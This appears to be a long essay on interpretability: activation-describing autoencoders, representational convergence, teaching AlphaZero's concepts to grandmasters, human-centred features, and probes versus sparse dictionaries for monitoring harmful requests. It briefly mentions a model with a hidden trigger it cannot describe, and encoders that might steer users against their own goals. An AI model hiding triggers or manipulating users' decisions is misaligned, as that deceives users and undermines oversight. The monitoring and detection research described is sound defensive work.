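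Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not reliable enough to be the main line of defence. This fits the experiments, in which the descriptions were good for raising suspicions but poor for settling details. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

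### Models that do not use words

The NLAs in these studies all describe language models, and the design depends on that. A copy of the target can learn to describe the target's activations because it already writes English. A copy of ESM-2 would output amino acids, and a copy of an image classifier would output class scores. For models like these, someone would have to connect a separate language model to activations it has never encountered and supply warm-start text, which is scarce for data such as sensor recordings.

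Invented details would also be harder to catch, because checking a claim about a protein's binding site may take a laboratory, while anyone can check whether a passage mentions a white jacket. A language model that had identified the protein family could fill its description with textbook facts about the family that may not be true of this protein. The reconstructor might reward these facts for the same reason it rewards the wrong king.

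For now, it is more practical to describe such models in words by labeling one feature at a time from examples. How well this works depends heavily on the data, as the labels for speech, image and protein features showed. In language models, an NLA might supply labels with less effort. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a verbalizer directions from a dictionary instead of activations. Some of the resulting labels were passable, but Lin and Chanin call the trial "super unscientific".

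Labels improve when the labeller can run experiments. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to describe neurons in a language model. An agent studying an image network could similarly test labels by editing pictures. For the entry that Klotz and colleagues matched to "sports ball", it could remove the ball from a tennis scene, then add a ball to a picture of a kitchen table. If the entry stayed active in the tennis scene and inactive in the kitchen picture, "tennis scene" would be the better label.

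Words work well for a feature that people already have a term for and that is either present or absent, such as glycine at every third position. They work less well for gradual properties. Eight evenly spaced colour names divide the circle of hues into arcs of 45 degrees, so a name can be off by up to 22.5 degrees, while a colour swatch can show the exact hue. For a timbre, or a slider whose effect people can see but not name, a few sound clips or pictures are likely to convey more than a paragraph. Some information may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger that it can't describe, even though other methods can detect it.

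Examples have the opposite weakness, because they illustrate a feature but don't show which part of the picture matters. Someone who sees four tennis scenes can't tell whether the feature responds to the ball, the racket or the court. A short description can narrow this down, and a picture with only one of the three can test the description.

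## Whether networks and people share concepts, and how people learn new ones

Words and examples can convey a feature only to someone who already has the concept or can learn it. Across 835 image models, Zimmermann and colleagues found that better models tended to be harder to understand. There is probably a weak step, then, in the general argument that people will usually have a network's concepts or be able to learn them. According to that argument, capable networks develop similar representations because they all have to capture the structure of the same world. Human concepts capture that structure too, so networks should become easier to understand as they improve.

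### Are capable networks becoming alike?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what people perceive. The paper compares two networks by the neighbours of each representation rather than by individual numbers. For each photograph, it lists the ten photographs with the closest representations in each network. The score is the fraction that appear on both lists, so four shared photographs give 0.4. The score for the two networks is the average over all the photographs.

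Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more alike by this measure. Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models photographs from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

The agreement still reached only 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours in lists of ten. Chance would give about 0.01 for 1,000 photographs, so the resemblance is real. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences. More detailed captions raised the score, so part of the gap comes from captions that omit what the photograph shows.

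Even a perfect score would not make a network's components readable. Code A and Code B for the discs would score 1 against each other, because rotating the axes doesn't change which discs are close together. A network could therefore match people's judgments of similarity exactly, even if its individual numbers didn't correspond to anything people could name.

There is also a problem with how researchers measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One reason is width, the number of components. A popular measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the pairwise similarities at once. For two unrelated sets of pure noise with d components and n examples, it comes to about

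(d/n) / (1 + d/n)

With 1,000 examples, noise scores about 0.09 when it has 100 components and 0.5 when it has 1,000. The neighbour measure is much safer because its chance level depends on the length of the lists, not the number of components.

Deeper networks also have more chances of a lucky match, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks of 12 layers have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two of 48 layers have 2,304.

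Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by randomly shuffling which caption goes with which photograph. They recompute the score after each of many shuffles and count only the part of the original score that exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores. If the original score was the best of 144, each shuffled score is also the best of 144. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for measures of overall structure. Agreement on which items are nearest neighbours remained, but agreement on how far away those neighbours are did not.

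The correction may go too far. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the global trend can vanish because of how the correction treats the best of many layers, so global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the measures that kept their trend differ from the others in both scale and what they compare, which makes the contrast between local and global structure hard to interpret.

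Training may not be what makes networks similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA similarity of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained ones with random weights. Much of the similarity therefore comes from the shared design, and training made the models less alike. The remaining similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was strongest on hard problems that the models got wrong. CKA is sensitive to network width, so the absolute scores may be inflated, but width alone doesn't explain why training lowered them.

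*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that networks' representations converge "overwhelming" but says there is no consensus on what they converge to. The safest reading is that capable networks increasingly represent the same inputs as close neighbours, and that nobody has yet established much more.

### Does the world explain the resemblance?

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why networks that model the same world should develop similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Larger networks are more likely to be able to learn the best solution, if there is one. Networks are also biased toward simple solutions, which narrows the range they are likely to learn.

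They also prove convergence for an idealised world, in which a network learns to tell whether two observations tend to occur close together in time. The best representation f then satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. Suppose "beach" and "sea" each account for 10% of observations and the pair has a probability of 5%. The ratio is 0.05 / 0.01 = 5, and its logarithm is 1.61. A network that learns from photographs and one that learns from captions will both arrive at 1.61, as long as every event has exactly one photograph and one caption. The formula fixes only the products f(a) · f(b), which again stay the same if someone rotates the axes.

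Real observations violate the assumption, because photographs and captions each leave things out. Huh and colleagues note that a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Still, they found roughly the same arrangement of colours whether they derived it from which words occur together in text, which pixels occur together in images, or human perception. This is good evidence that representations can match on a property that all three sources record.

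*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the underlying reality in this theory is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it. The formula partly answers this, since it describes a definite set of similarities that a network can reach. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more practical problem that networks may agree because they share a spurious correlation. For example, if cows in photographs nearly always stand on grass, two networks could both place cows near each other because of the grass. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that developers often try to build systems that reason like people, and that networks run on similar hardware, so some of the convergence may come from the developers.

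### One skull, two networks

Networks can also behave identically while working very differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network generated each picture by taking each pixel's position and outputting its colour. Visitors picked the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and the program produced variations on the networks behind them. Over many generations, this led to a picture of a skull.

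Kumar and colleagues started with random weights in a network with the same layout as the one that produced the skull, and trained it in the usual way to output the same skull. The two pictures were practically identical. The only input to these networks is a position, so each neuron's activations also form a picture. This let the researchers view the whole computation.

In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and different neurons corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Changing one weight opened the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. The trained network was a patchwork with no symmetry until its last layer, and changing any of its weights distorted the skull. Kumar and colleagues call this kind of representation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate parts of the network represent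 a single concept, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, which stores each regularity once and keeps independent properties separate.

The trained network's disorder doesn't seem to come from having the same tidy features on rotated axes, as in Code B. Kumar and colleagues checked this by looking along the main directions of variation and by changing the weights in random directions, and the disorder remained.

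Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, show why the inside matters even when the output is right. Consider the V-shaped function y = |x|. A unified network can compute it as

y = k × [ max(0, x) + max(0, −x) ]

with k = 1. Raising k to 1.2 makes both sides steeper, even if all the new examples come from the right-hand side. An ordinary trained network usually has no single weight that does this. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks towards a variation and back again, using only the right-hand side, and then measured the error on the left. Unified networks forgot substantially less of the original function, and the same was true for pictures. The advantage had limits. When the new slope was too far from the old one, training broke the symmetry anyway.

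The same example suggests that the data don't determine one best representation. Between −1 and 1, y = |x| is also part of a repeating triangle wave. A network built on the wave would be just as tidy, but its natural variations might change the frequency instead of the slope. Lehman and Stanley say that the best choice may depend on what the experimenter wants, or that there may be no single best one. The identifiability problem thus applies to a network's whole computation, not just its output code.

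The skull network is weak evidence against convergence in large models, because it had only one picture to learn and Huh and colleagues argue that convergence comes from having to solve many tasks. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might unify a fractured representation. For example, GPT-3, an early language model, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, while its successor GPT-4 could do both. But Kumar and colleagues point out that better answers could also come from more fragments that cover more cases, and that we can't tell which happened by looking at the answers.

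People also influenced the tidy skull network by choosing its ancestors by eye, for thousands of small reasons. They may have favoured networks whose variations made sense to them. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with vision-language models making the choices. The skull network it examined was less fractured internally than the conventionally trained one, but did not divide neatly into features such as an opening mouth. Human taste may therefore partly explain why the original network was so readable, though a single skull from the rerun is not enough to prove this.

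Language models that did learn from broad data provide better evidence. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tested whether models use the same method to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. For each model, the researchers created variants by altering parts that play no role in the task. If two models use the same method, each should resemble the other's variants as closely as its own. The resulting similarity score was 0.73 within one family of models and 0.92 within the other, despite large differences in size, but only 0.13 between the families. This suggests that the two families use different methods, as earlier researchers had concluded from examining the models' internal parts. All these models learned from the same kind of text, yet this did not lead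 them to a single method. They were small by current standards, with at most 2.9 billion parameters, and larger models could differ less.

### What people find similar

It is easier to test whether networks and people judge similarity alike than whether they share named concepts. In an odd-one-out task, people look at three pictures and pick the one that doesn't belong. A network's answer is the picture left out of the pair with the closest representations. Given a green frog, a green leaf and a brown dog, a network that groups pictures by colour would pick the dog, while most people would probably pick the leaf.

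Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used such judgements to find where vision models differ from people. People organise things at several levels, from fine distinctions, such as breeds of dog, to broad ones, such as living and non-living things, and the models did not capture all of these levels well. The researchers trained one model to imitate human judgements, then used it as a teacher to adjust other models. The adjusted models matched people's choices and uncertainty more closely and generalised better on other visual tasks.

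This result supports both sides. The models had learned from enormous collections of pictures and still lacked part of the human arrangement, so competence alone had not produced that part. In 2023, Muttenthaler and other colleagues had already found that a model's size and design made little difference to its agreement with people, while its training data and objective mattered much more. But the human arrangement also improved the models' performance, which would be odd if human categories were only a habit of speech. Those categories probably reflect useful structure in the world.

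AlphaZero gives even clearer evidence of shared concepts, because *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in a network that had learned only from its own games. But AlphaZero plays far better than any person, so it may also have concepts that people lack.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find such concepts and teach them to some of the world's best players. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and contains nothing superfluous. They represented each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations.

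They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, enough to score about 61% against the weaker one. The ideas that separate them are therefore likely to be advanced.

Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected and looked for a vector v such that

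v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in a rejected one. They also made v sparse, so that it used as few components as possible. If one component is always higher in the preferred line and the others vary, a vector with only that component is enough. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. Nobody had to supply a label at any stage.

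Many of the resulting vectors were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice.

- *Teachability.* They looked for new positions in which the same vector separated good continuations from bad ones. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Useful concepts improved the student faster than random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
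- *Novelty.* They recorded the network's activations on AlphaZero's games and on grandmasters' games, and found the main directions of variation in each set. A concept passed if the directions from AlphaZero's games always rebuilt its vector more accurately than an equal number of directions from human games. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

Together, the filters kept about 17 of every 1,000 candidate concepts. The novelty filter compares only games, and a grandmaster may know an idea but rarely get to play it, so a concept could pass without being new to people.

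Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked on three or four concepts each. They tried to solve four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
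|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

One puzzle shows what they had to learn. The grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This lured the pawn forward and weakened Black's king. Several moves later, the weakness made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for two lesser pieces, even with no immediate win. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but players rarely give up a queen for a long-term advantage. On another puzzle for the same concept, the grandmaster described part of AlphaZero's plan as "not natural". He solved none of this concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

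All four players improved, but the sample is tiny. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for that average, which is hard to reconcile with those counts. If the concepts are independent, the standard error would have to be at least about 0.32. The gain would still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

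A more serious weakness is that no grandmaster studied random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison, as the student networks did. The lesson may only have taught the players to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that players this strong already look for such moves routinely. That is plausible, although the first grandmaster's score of 0 out of 12 suggests there was room to learn what kind of answer AlphaZero would give. The study is good evidence that people can learn something from a network's internal concepts through examples alone, but weaker evidence that they learned those particular concepts.

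The experiment also shows a difference between using a concept and describing it. The researchers wrote that it may not be clear exactly what the two puzzles for this concept have in common. They related it to named concepts, such as control of space, but this described it only partially. The players still found some of the right moves.

### New words for machine concepts

Chess players are used to learning from puzzles, but most people would find it hard to discuss a concept they can only illustrate. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words. They argue that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, so existing words will often fit a machine's concepts badly. Schut and colleagues similarly argue that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept resemble old ones. A good new word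 should be general enough to reuse and precise enough to convey something.

A language model can learn such a word while all its existing weights stay frozen. Researchers add the word to the model's vocabulary with its own list of numbers, then adjust only those numbers until prompts containing the word lead to the desired kind of answer. Hewitt and colleagues made one word for the length of an answer and another for more varied answers, and both gave users some control over the model.

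People already had these two concepts, so the experiment taught human concepts to a machine. In a follow-up later in 2025, Hewitt, Geirhos, Kim and Oyvind Tafjord extended the method to concepts such as flattery and wrong answers. They also asked the model what each new word meant. To test each explanation, they put it in a prompt in place of the word and checked whether the model behaved the same way.

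Some explanations worked for the model but not for people. They contained ordinary words that looked unrelated to the concept but had a similar effect on the model's behaviour. This resembles the private codes that a natural language autoencoder could develop. The experiments measured the new word's effect on the model, so they don't show whether anyone learned a machine's concept from it. A word belongs to a shared language only if the person and the model apply it to the same things. The name transfer game could test this by teaching a person the new word from examples, showing them new cases, and comparing their answers with the model's activations.

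A new word also can't replace the teaching. Even if the concept had been called "blick" from the start, the grandmasters would still have needed the puzzles to learn it. But afterwards they could have used the word to tell each other when to look for the concept, which is much of what chess players use words such as "fork" and "pin" for.

### What would an unlearnable concept look like?

People's failure to recognise a feature doesn't show that they can't learn it. Most participants in the tests on image networks saw a few examples once and had no lessons, and a beginner would fail a test on chess strategy for the same reason. To show that people can't learn a concept, an experiment would have to establish that the network relies on it and that another network can learn it from the same examples. People with the relevant expertise would then need plenty of examples, time and feedback, in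 more than one form. If they still did no better on new cases than people who studied unrelated material, the concept would be a good candidate for one that people can't learn.

Learning a concept is different from being able to apply it unaided. A child can learn what odd and even mean and use a pencil to find the parity of a random string of a million bits, though nobody could work it out at a glance. People couldn't learn a feature that amounts to a huge list of unrelated cases, but by Schut and colleagues' definition it would hardly be a concept, because it has no compact content to pass on. The interesting case between these is a pattern that is compact for a network but that no person can take in, even with help.

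Luck can explain why the grandmasters did not improve on five of the chess concepts, so those five were not necessarily harder to learn. Suppose every concept was equally learnable and teaching raised the chance of solving a puzzle from 25% to 47%, the overall rates. With four puzzles before teaching and four after, a player would still show no improvement on about 38% of the concepts, or about five of 13. The filters had also removed every concept that another network could not learn quickly, so the grandmasters may never have seen the hardest ones.

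The successes don't prove that people can learn everything either, since in the known cases people learned new facts or new combinations of concepts they already had. The bishop trick combines a provoked weakness with a sacrifice. The network that learned modular addition used a Fourier transform, which mathematicians had long understood. In biology, a dictionary entry revealed a missing label in a protein database, and people could check the finding, but the pattern was already in another database.

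Chess is still one of the best places to look for an unlearnable concept, because a stronger player can mark every answer. But a study would need roughly 70 puzzles before the lesson and 70 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 47% on a single concept, and each grandmaster saw at most 48 in total.

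## What "best" means when a person must use the representation

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts couldn't always put them into words, but they chose better moves afterwards. We can rank representations by how well people make decisions with them. This replaces the class of readers in the definition of usable information with a particular person.

Suppose an encoder g turns a case x into a representation, a person h looks at it and chooses an action, and the outcome y determines how good the action was. The value of the encoder to that person is

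V(g, h) = E[ U(y, h(g(x))) ] − E[ C(g(x), h) ]

where U is the worth of the action given the outcome, and C is the cost of reading the representation in time and effort. The best encoder for h is the one with the highest V. Both terms need the same unit, so someone has to decide how many minutes of a doctor's time one avoided mistake is worth.

Suppose a person has to say whether a disc is larger than average. A correct answer scores 1, minus 0.02 for reading one number or 0.10 for adding two. With Code A, the pair (s, b), reading s always gives the right answer, so the code scores 0.98. With Code B, the pair (u, v), reading u gives the right answer only 75% of the time, so the code scores 0.73 on average. Adding u and v always gives the right answer, so Code B scores 0.90 for someone who can add. If the question is instead whether size and brightness add up to more than zero, the two codes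 swap scores.

Unlike the ideal reader that usable information assumes, a real person may not read a representation well or know when to ignore it.

### Training an encoder on people's decisions

Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, trained encoders to improve people's decisions. They minimised the expected loss from those decisions, which corresponds to the first term of V, and left out the cost of reading. The difficulty is that training needs to know how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and nobody can calculate that through a person's mind. So they trained a small network ĥ to imitate the person, and repeated four steps:

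1. Turn some examples into pictures with the current encoder, and ask people to make decisions from them.
2. Train ĥ to predict those decisions from the representations.
3. Keep ĥ fixed and adjust the encoder φ to minimise Σ ℓ(yᵢ, ĥ(φ(xᵢ))), where ℓ is the loss from a decision.
4. Show people the new pictures and start again.

The imitation, ĥ, only has to be accurate for pictures like the current ones. Once the encoder changes, ĥ may no longer predict people's answers well, so the researchers have to ask them again.

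In the first experiment, each example was a cloud of 40 points in three dimensions. The points formed an X or an O when seen from the right direction. The encoder chose the direction, and 12 computer science students said which letter they saw. Their accuracy rose from 68% in the first round to 91% in the fifth, although nobody told them whether their answers were right. The test ended as soon as someone got all 15 answers in a round right, which tends to raise final scores. But a person whose accuracy stayed at 68% would have less than a 2% chance of a perfect round in five tries.

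One starting direction let a computer classifier tell the letters apart perfectly, but people couldn't make out the shapes. The best direction could also depend on the person. Someone who associated X with straight lines could train the encoder to show any view with many points in a line.

The second experiment used real loans, and crowd workers decided which ones to approve. They saw the main facts about each loan and a computer-generated face whose expression the encoder controlled. The face represented an assistant, not the applicant. After six rounds and about 6,000 decisions, people were right 69% of the time, compared with 57.5% with the facts alone. Those who saw a predicted probability instead of a face scored about 70%, and the model that made the predictions scored 73%. In the first round, when the expressions were still random, people did worse with the face than without it, so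 they were not ignoring it.

People were therefore no more accurate with the face than with a number, but the face did change how they made decisions. With the face, 83% said they relied on the loan data at least as much as on the advice, compared with 47% with the number. However, people would have been right more often if they had simply followed the model. Relying on their own judgement helps people most when they know something the model doesn't.

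Hilgard and colleagues simulated that situation in their third experiment. A patient's risk depended on diabetes, heart disease and how long the patient had waited before coming to hospital. The doctor knew the length of the delay. The model's inputs left it out but included the patient's race and income, which partly predicted it.

| Simulated doctor | Accuracy with the ordinary model | Accuracy with a model trained for that doctor |
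|---|---|---|
| Never uses the delay | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Uses it more often if race and income have little weight | 89.4% | 100% |
| Same, but knows only whether the delay was long | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| Always adds it | 67.4% | 100% |

On its own, the ordinary model was 89.0% accurate. It gave weight to race and income because they helped predict the delay, so a doctor who added the real delay counted the delay twice. A model that left out race and income would predict less well alone but work better with this doctor. The doctors followed rules that the researchers had written, so the experiment shows that the models' ranking can reverse but not how often it does in hospitals.

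Good decisions don't prove that the person understood the representation either, because an encoder could succeed by exploiting people's habits. Hilgard and colleagues warn that the goals of a system trained to influence decisions may conflict with its users' goals.

### Which features suit which user

*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features and found that only 30 defined the term or gave a way to measure it. Seven of those 30 defined them as features that people had chosen or built, or features similar to those. Only one paper measured interpretability with a user study.

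They propose ten properties to replace the single word "interpretable". Here are eight of them, each with a feature that lacks it:

| Property | What it requires | A feature that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | It correlates with the target | A car's colour, for predicting its top speed |
| Model-ready | It has the format and scale used in training | Horsepower before rescaling |
| Readable | Users know the words or codes | "x12" |
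| Human-worded | Users would put it that way themselves | "role of child is sibling is FALSE" |
| Understandable | It is a real quantity that users can reason about | The logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | Users have reason to think it matters | Parents' missing birth dates, as a sign of lower risk to a child |
| Trackable | Users can trace it to the raw data | A filled-in sensor reading with no mark to show it |
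| Simulatable | Users could recompute it from the raw data | "Test grade over time" |

"Simulatable" here describes a single feature, not a whole model. The other two properties are that the model can take the feature as input and that the feature expresses an abstract concept, such as a student's "participation".

Developers mainly need features that are predictive and model-ready, while decision-makers in a field usually need the other properties. But decision-makers can want opposite things from one another. Zytek and colleagues worked with social workers who screened reports of child abuse using a model with more than 400 features. They suggest that combining the counts of physical, sexual and emotional abuse referrals into one total would reduce the overload. But doctors predicting complications after heart surgery found some averages less useful than the original signals, such as the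 pulse trace. Security analysts also preferred the relevant lines of a log to the features computed from them. These lessons come from the researchers' own projects with tables and time series, not from controlled comparisons.

The choice of features also determines which question an explanation answers. *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) examines explanations made by dividing a picture into segments, hiding some of them and recording how the model's output changes. In one example, an image model identified an Eskimo dog with 83% confidence. Hiding all but one segment reduced that confidence to 77% when each hidden segment was filled with its own average colour, but to 9% when the hidden segments were filled with black.

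Average colours can leave visible outlines, so they had not really removed the dog, and someone who saw only the 77% might wrongly conclude that the hidden segments hardly mattered. Black removes more, but may itself look like evidence for some class. A segment's importance is therefore undefined until someone specifies what replaces it. Numerical features raise a similar problem. If the feature is "contains 70 g of sugar per 100 g", foods with 0 g and 100 g both count as lacking it, whereas most people would want to know whether a food is high in sugar.

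### Three numbers for finding clouds

Sometimes a few well-chosen features are enough. Clouds over the Arctic are hard to detect from space because they look much like the snow and ice below them. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2008), in *Daytime Arctic cloud detection based on multi-angle satellite data with case studies*, used a satellite instrument called MISR, which views each place from nine angles. Instead of looking for clouds, they looked for clear ground, using three features:

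- *Correlation between views.* The ground lines up when one compares images from different angles, so its brightness patterns match. A cloud is above the ground and appears in a different place in each image, so the patterns don't match.
- *Variation in brightness.* Smooth ice has too little pattern for the correlation to work, but its low variation gives it away.
- *Forward brightness.* Clouds scatter more light forward than snow does. If F is the brightness in the forward view and N is the brightness from directly above, the feature is (F − N) / (F + N). It is 0.20 for F = 150 and N = 100, but only 0.02 for F = 104 and N = 100.

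A pixel counts as clear if its variation is below 2, or if its correlation is above 0.75 and its forward brightness is below a threshold set for each scene. On 5 million pixels labelled by experts, this rule classified every pixel and was 92% accurate. Of the instrument's two existing methods, one was 80% accurate on the 27% of pixels it could classify, and the other was 83% accurate on the 70% it could classify.

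Whether the three features "sufficed" depends on what they are compared with. In *Detection of daytime arctic clouds using MISR and MODIS data*, Shi, Clothiaux and colleagues (2007) trained the same simple classifier on different inputs from partly cloudy scenes. It scored 88.5% with the three features, 87.5% with MISR's raw brightness from five angles, and 96.4% with six measurements at other wavelengths from a second instrument, MODIS. The three features were thus about as useful to this classifier as MISR's raw values, but they left out much of the available information about clouds. All these scores are probably too high for whole scenes, because the experts did not label the edges of clouds.

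*Arctic Cloud Detection based on Multi-angle and Hyperspectral Satellite Images* (Yu, 2007) shows that the features' values for clear and cloudy pixels also stayed stable from one orbit to the next. The raw values shifted, so a classifier trained on them in one orbit did badly on another. The rule's accuracy fell to about 70% in a few areas, but people could work out why. Poorly aligned images lower the correlation and make clear ground look cloudy, while a very smooth cloud can pass for ice. Someone who knows this can check the alignment before trusting the result.

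### Does readability cost accuracy?

The cloud features were readable and at least as accurate as the raw values from the same instrument. This is a counterexample to the common claim that people have to give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin offered a general argument against the claim, which has three premises:

1. Data are limited and noisy, so many different models do almost as well as the best one. If L* is the lowest loss, these are all the models f with L(f) ≤ L* + ε, for some small ε.
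2. If this set is large, it probably contains at least one model that people can understand.
3. Someone can find that model.

So people can usually get a readable model by giving up at most ε in accuracy. Researchers can often check the first premise by training different models and comparing their scores. The third premise can fail because finding the simplest accurate model may take too much computation.

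The main gap is between the first premise and the second, since a large set of good models may not contain a simple one. Suppose the outcome depends on 1,000 unrelated exceptions to a rule, and a model can omit any five of them without losing more than ε. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose those five, so there are at least that many good models. Yet each one includes at least 995 exceptions, which is more than anyone could keep in mind.

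Rudin presented the second premise as likely, not certain, and the argument works best for tables whose columns already mean something to people. With pixels or protein sequences, someone first has to find readable features, and the argument doesn't establish that they exist. The evidence from trained models is mixed. Concept bottlenecks lowered accuracy on birds but not on knee X-rays, and Colin and colleagues found that more capable vision models were not easier to understand.

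A clinical example suggests that the trade-off may depend on how many features a person can handle. Hospitals record diagnoses with thousands of codes. Sorting these into familiar groups makes them readable but loses detail, while learned embeddings predict well but have no readable components. *xMICD* (Vatiwutipong, Keeratisiwakul and colleagues, 2026) uses the embedding to measure how similar a patient's diagnoses are to each group. With 209 or 553 groups, the resulting features predicted outcomes such as death in intensive care about as well as the embedding, so using named features lost little accuracy. With only 31 groups, they did substantially worse, though a doctor could read the shorter list faster.

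The feature names can also be misleading. For each diagnosis, the method rescales the similarities so that the closest group gets 1 and the furthest gets 0. Similarities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, even though the closest group was not very similar. In one version, a feature named after "Do Not Resuscitate" orders could be high for a patient who had no such order. Vatiwutipong and colleagues warn against reading the values literally. They rated the features on properties from Zytek and colleagues' list, but did not test whether doctors understood the features.

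### Three uses, three rankings

The value V depends on the user, the possible mistakes and the effort of reading the representation, so the same representations can rank differently for different uses. The table ranks three kinds of representation for making a clinical decision, making a scientific discovery and monitoring an AI system, with 1 as the best. No experiment has compared all three kinds in all three settings, so the ranking is an inference, and the lower places are less certain than the first.

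| | Clinical decision | Scientific discovery | Monitoring for a known danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named features linked to the raw data | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A probe for one target | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| A sparse dictionary | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A doctor making a clinical decision sees one patient at a time and often knows things that the model doesn't. Named features let her check what the model has already counted, so she can avoid the double counting in Hilgard and colleagues' simulation. A probe's score is quicker to read, but she can't tell whether it already reflects the patient's delay in coming to hospital. If she knows nothing extra and will follow the score, the probe becomes the best choice. A dictionary with thousands of entries takes too long to read during a consultation.

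A biologist hoping to make a discovery can spend weeks on a dictionary, because one real finding may justify the time spent on hundreds of useless entries. A probe finds only what someone has already labelled, and named features can reveal new relations between known concepts but not new concepts. A dictionary can reveal a pattern that nobody thought to look for, as when an entry from a protein model exposed a missing database label. But it may miss most of what is there. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data. A concept missing from the dictionary may therefore still be in the network. The value of a discovery is also hard to estimate in advance, since nobody yet knows the right answer.

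Monitoring an AI system may require checking millions of requests, far more than people can read. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches every harmful request but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. People then have to review about 100 false alarms for each real case. An accurate program that takes little compute therefore has to check the requests first, and readability matters mainly for the few cases that reach a person.

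In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes with dictionaries for detecting requests with harmful intent. They trained detectors on activations from Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, and tested them on requests from other datasets, with forms of disguise that were not in the training data. They expected the dictionaries to do better, because a detector based on a few meaningful entries should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

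Instead, a linear probe on the full activations ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 out of 1 on unfamiliar requests. A detector using one dictionary entry could not fit the training examples. A detector using about 20 entries could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse on activations rebuilt by the dictionary, so the dictionary had lost some of the relevant information. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the dictionary had failed to learn the right concepts or whether harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts.

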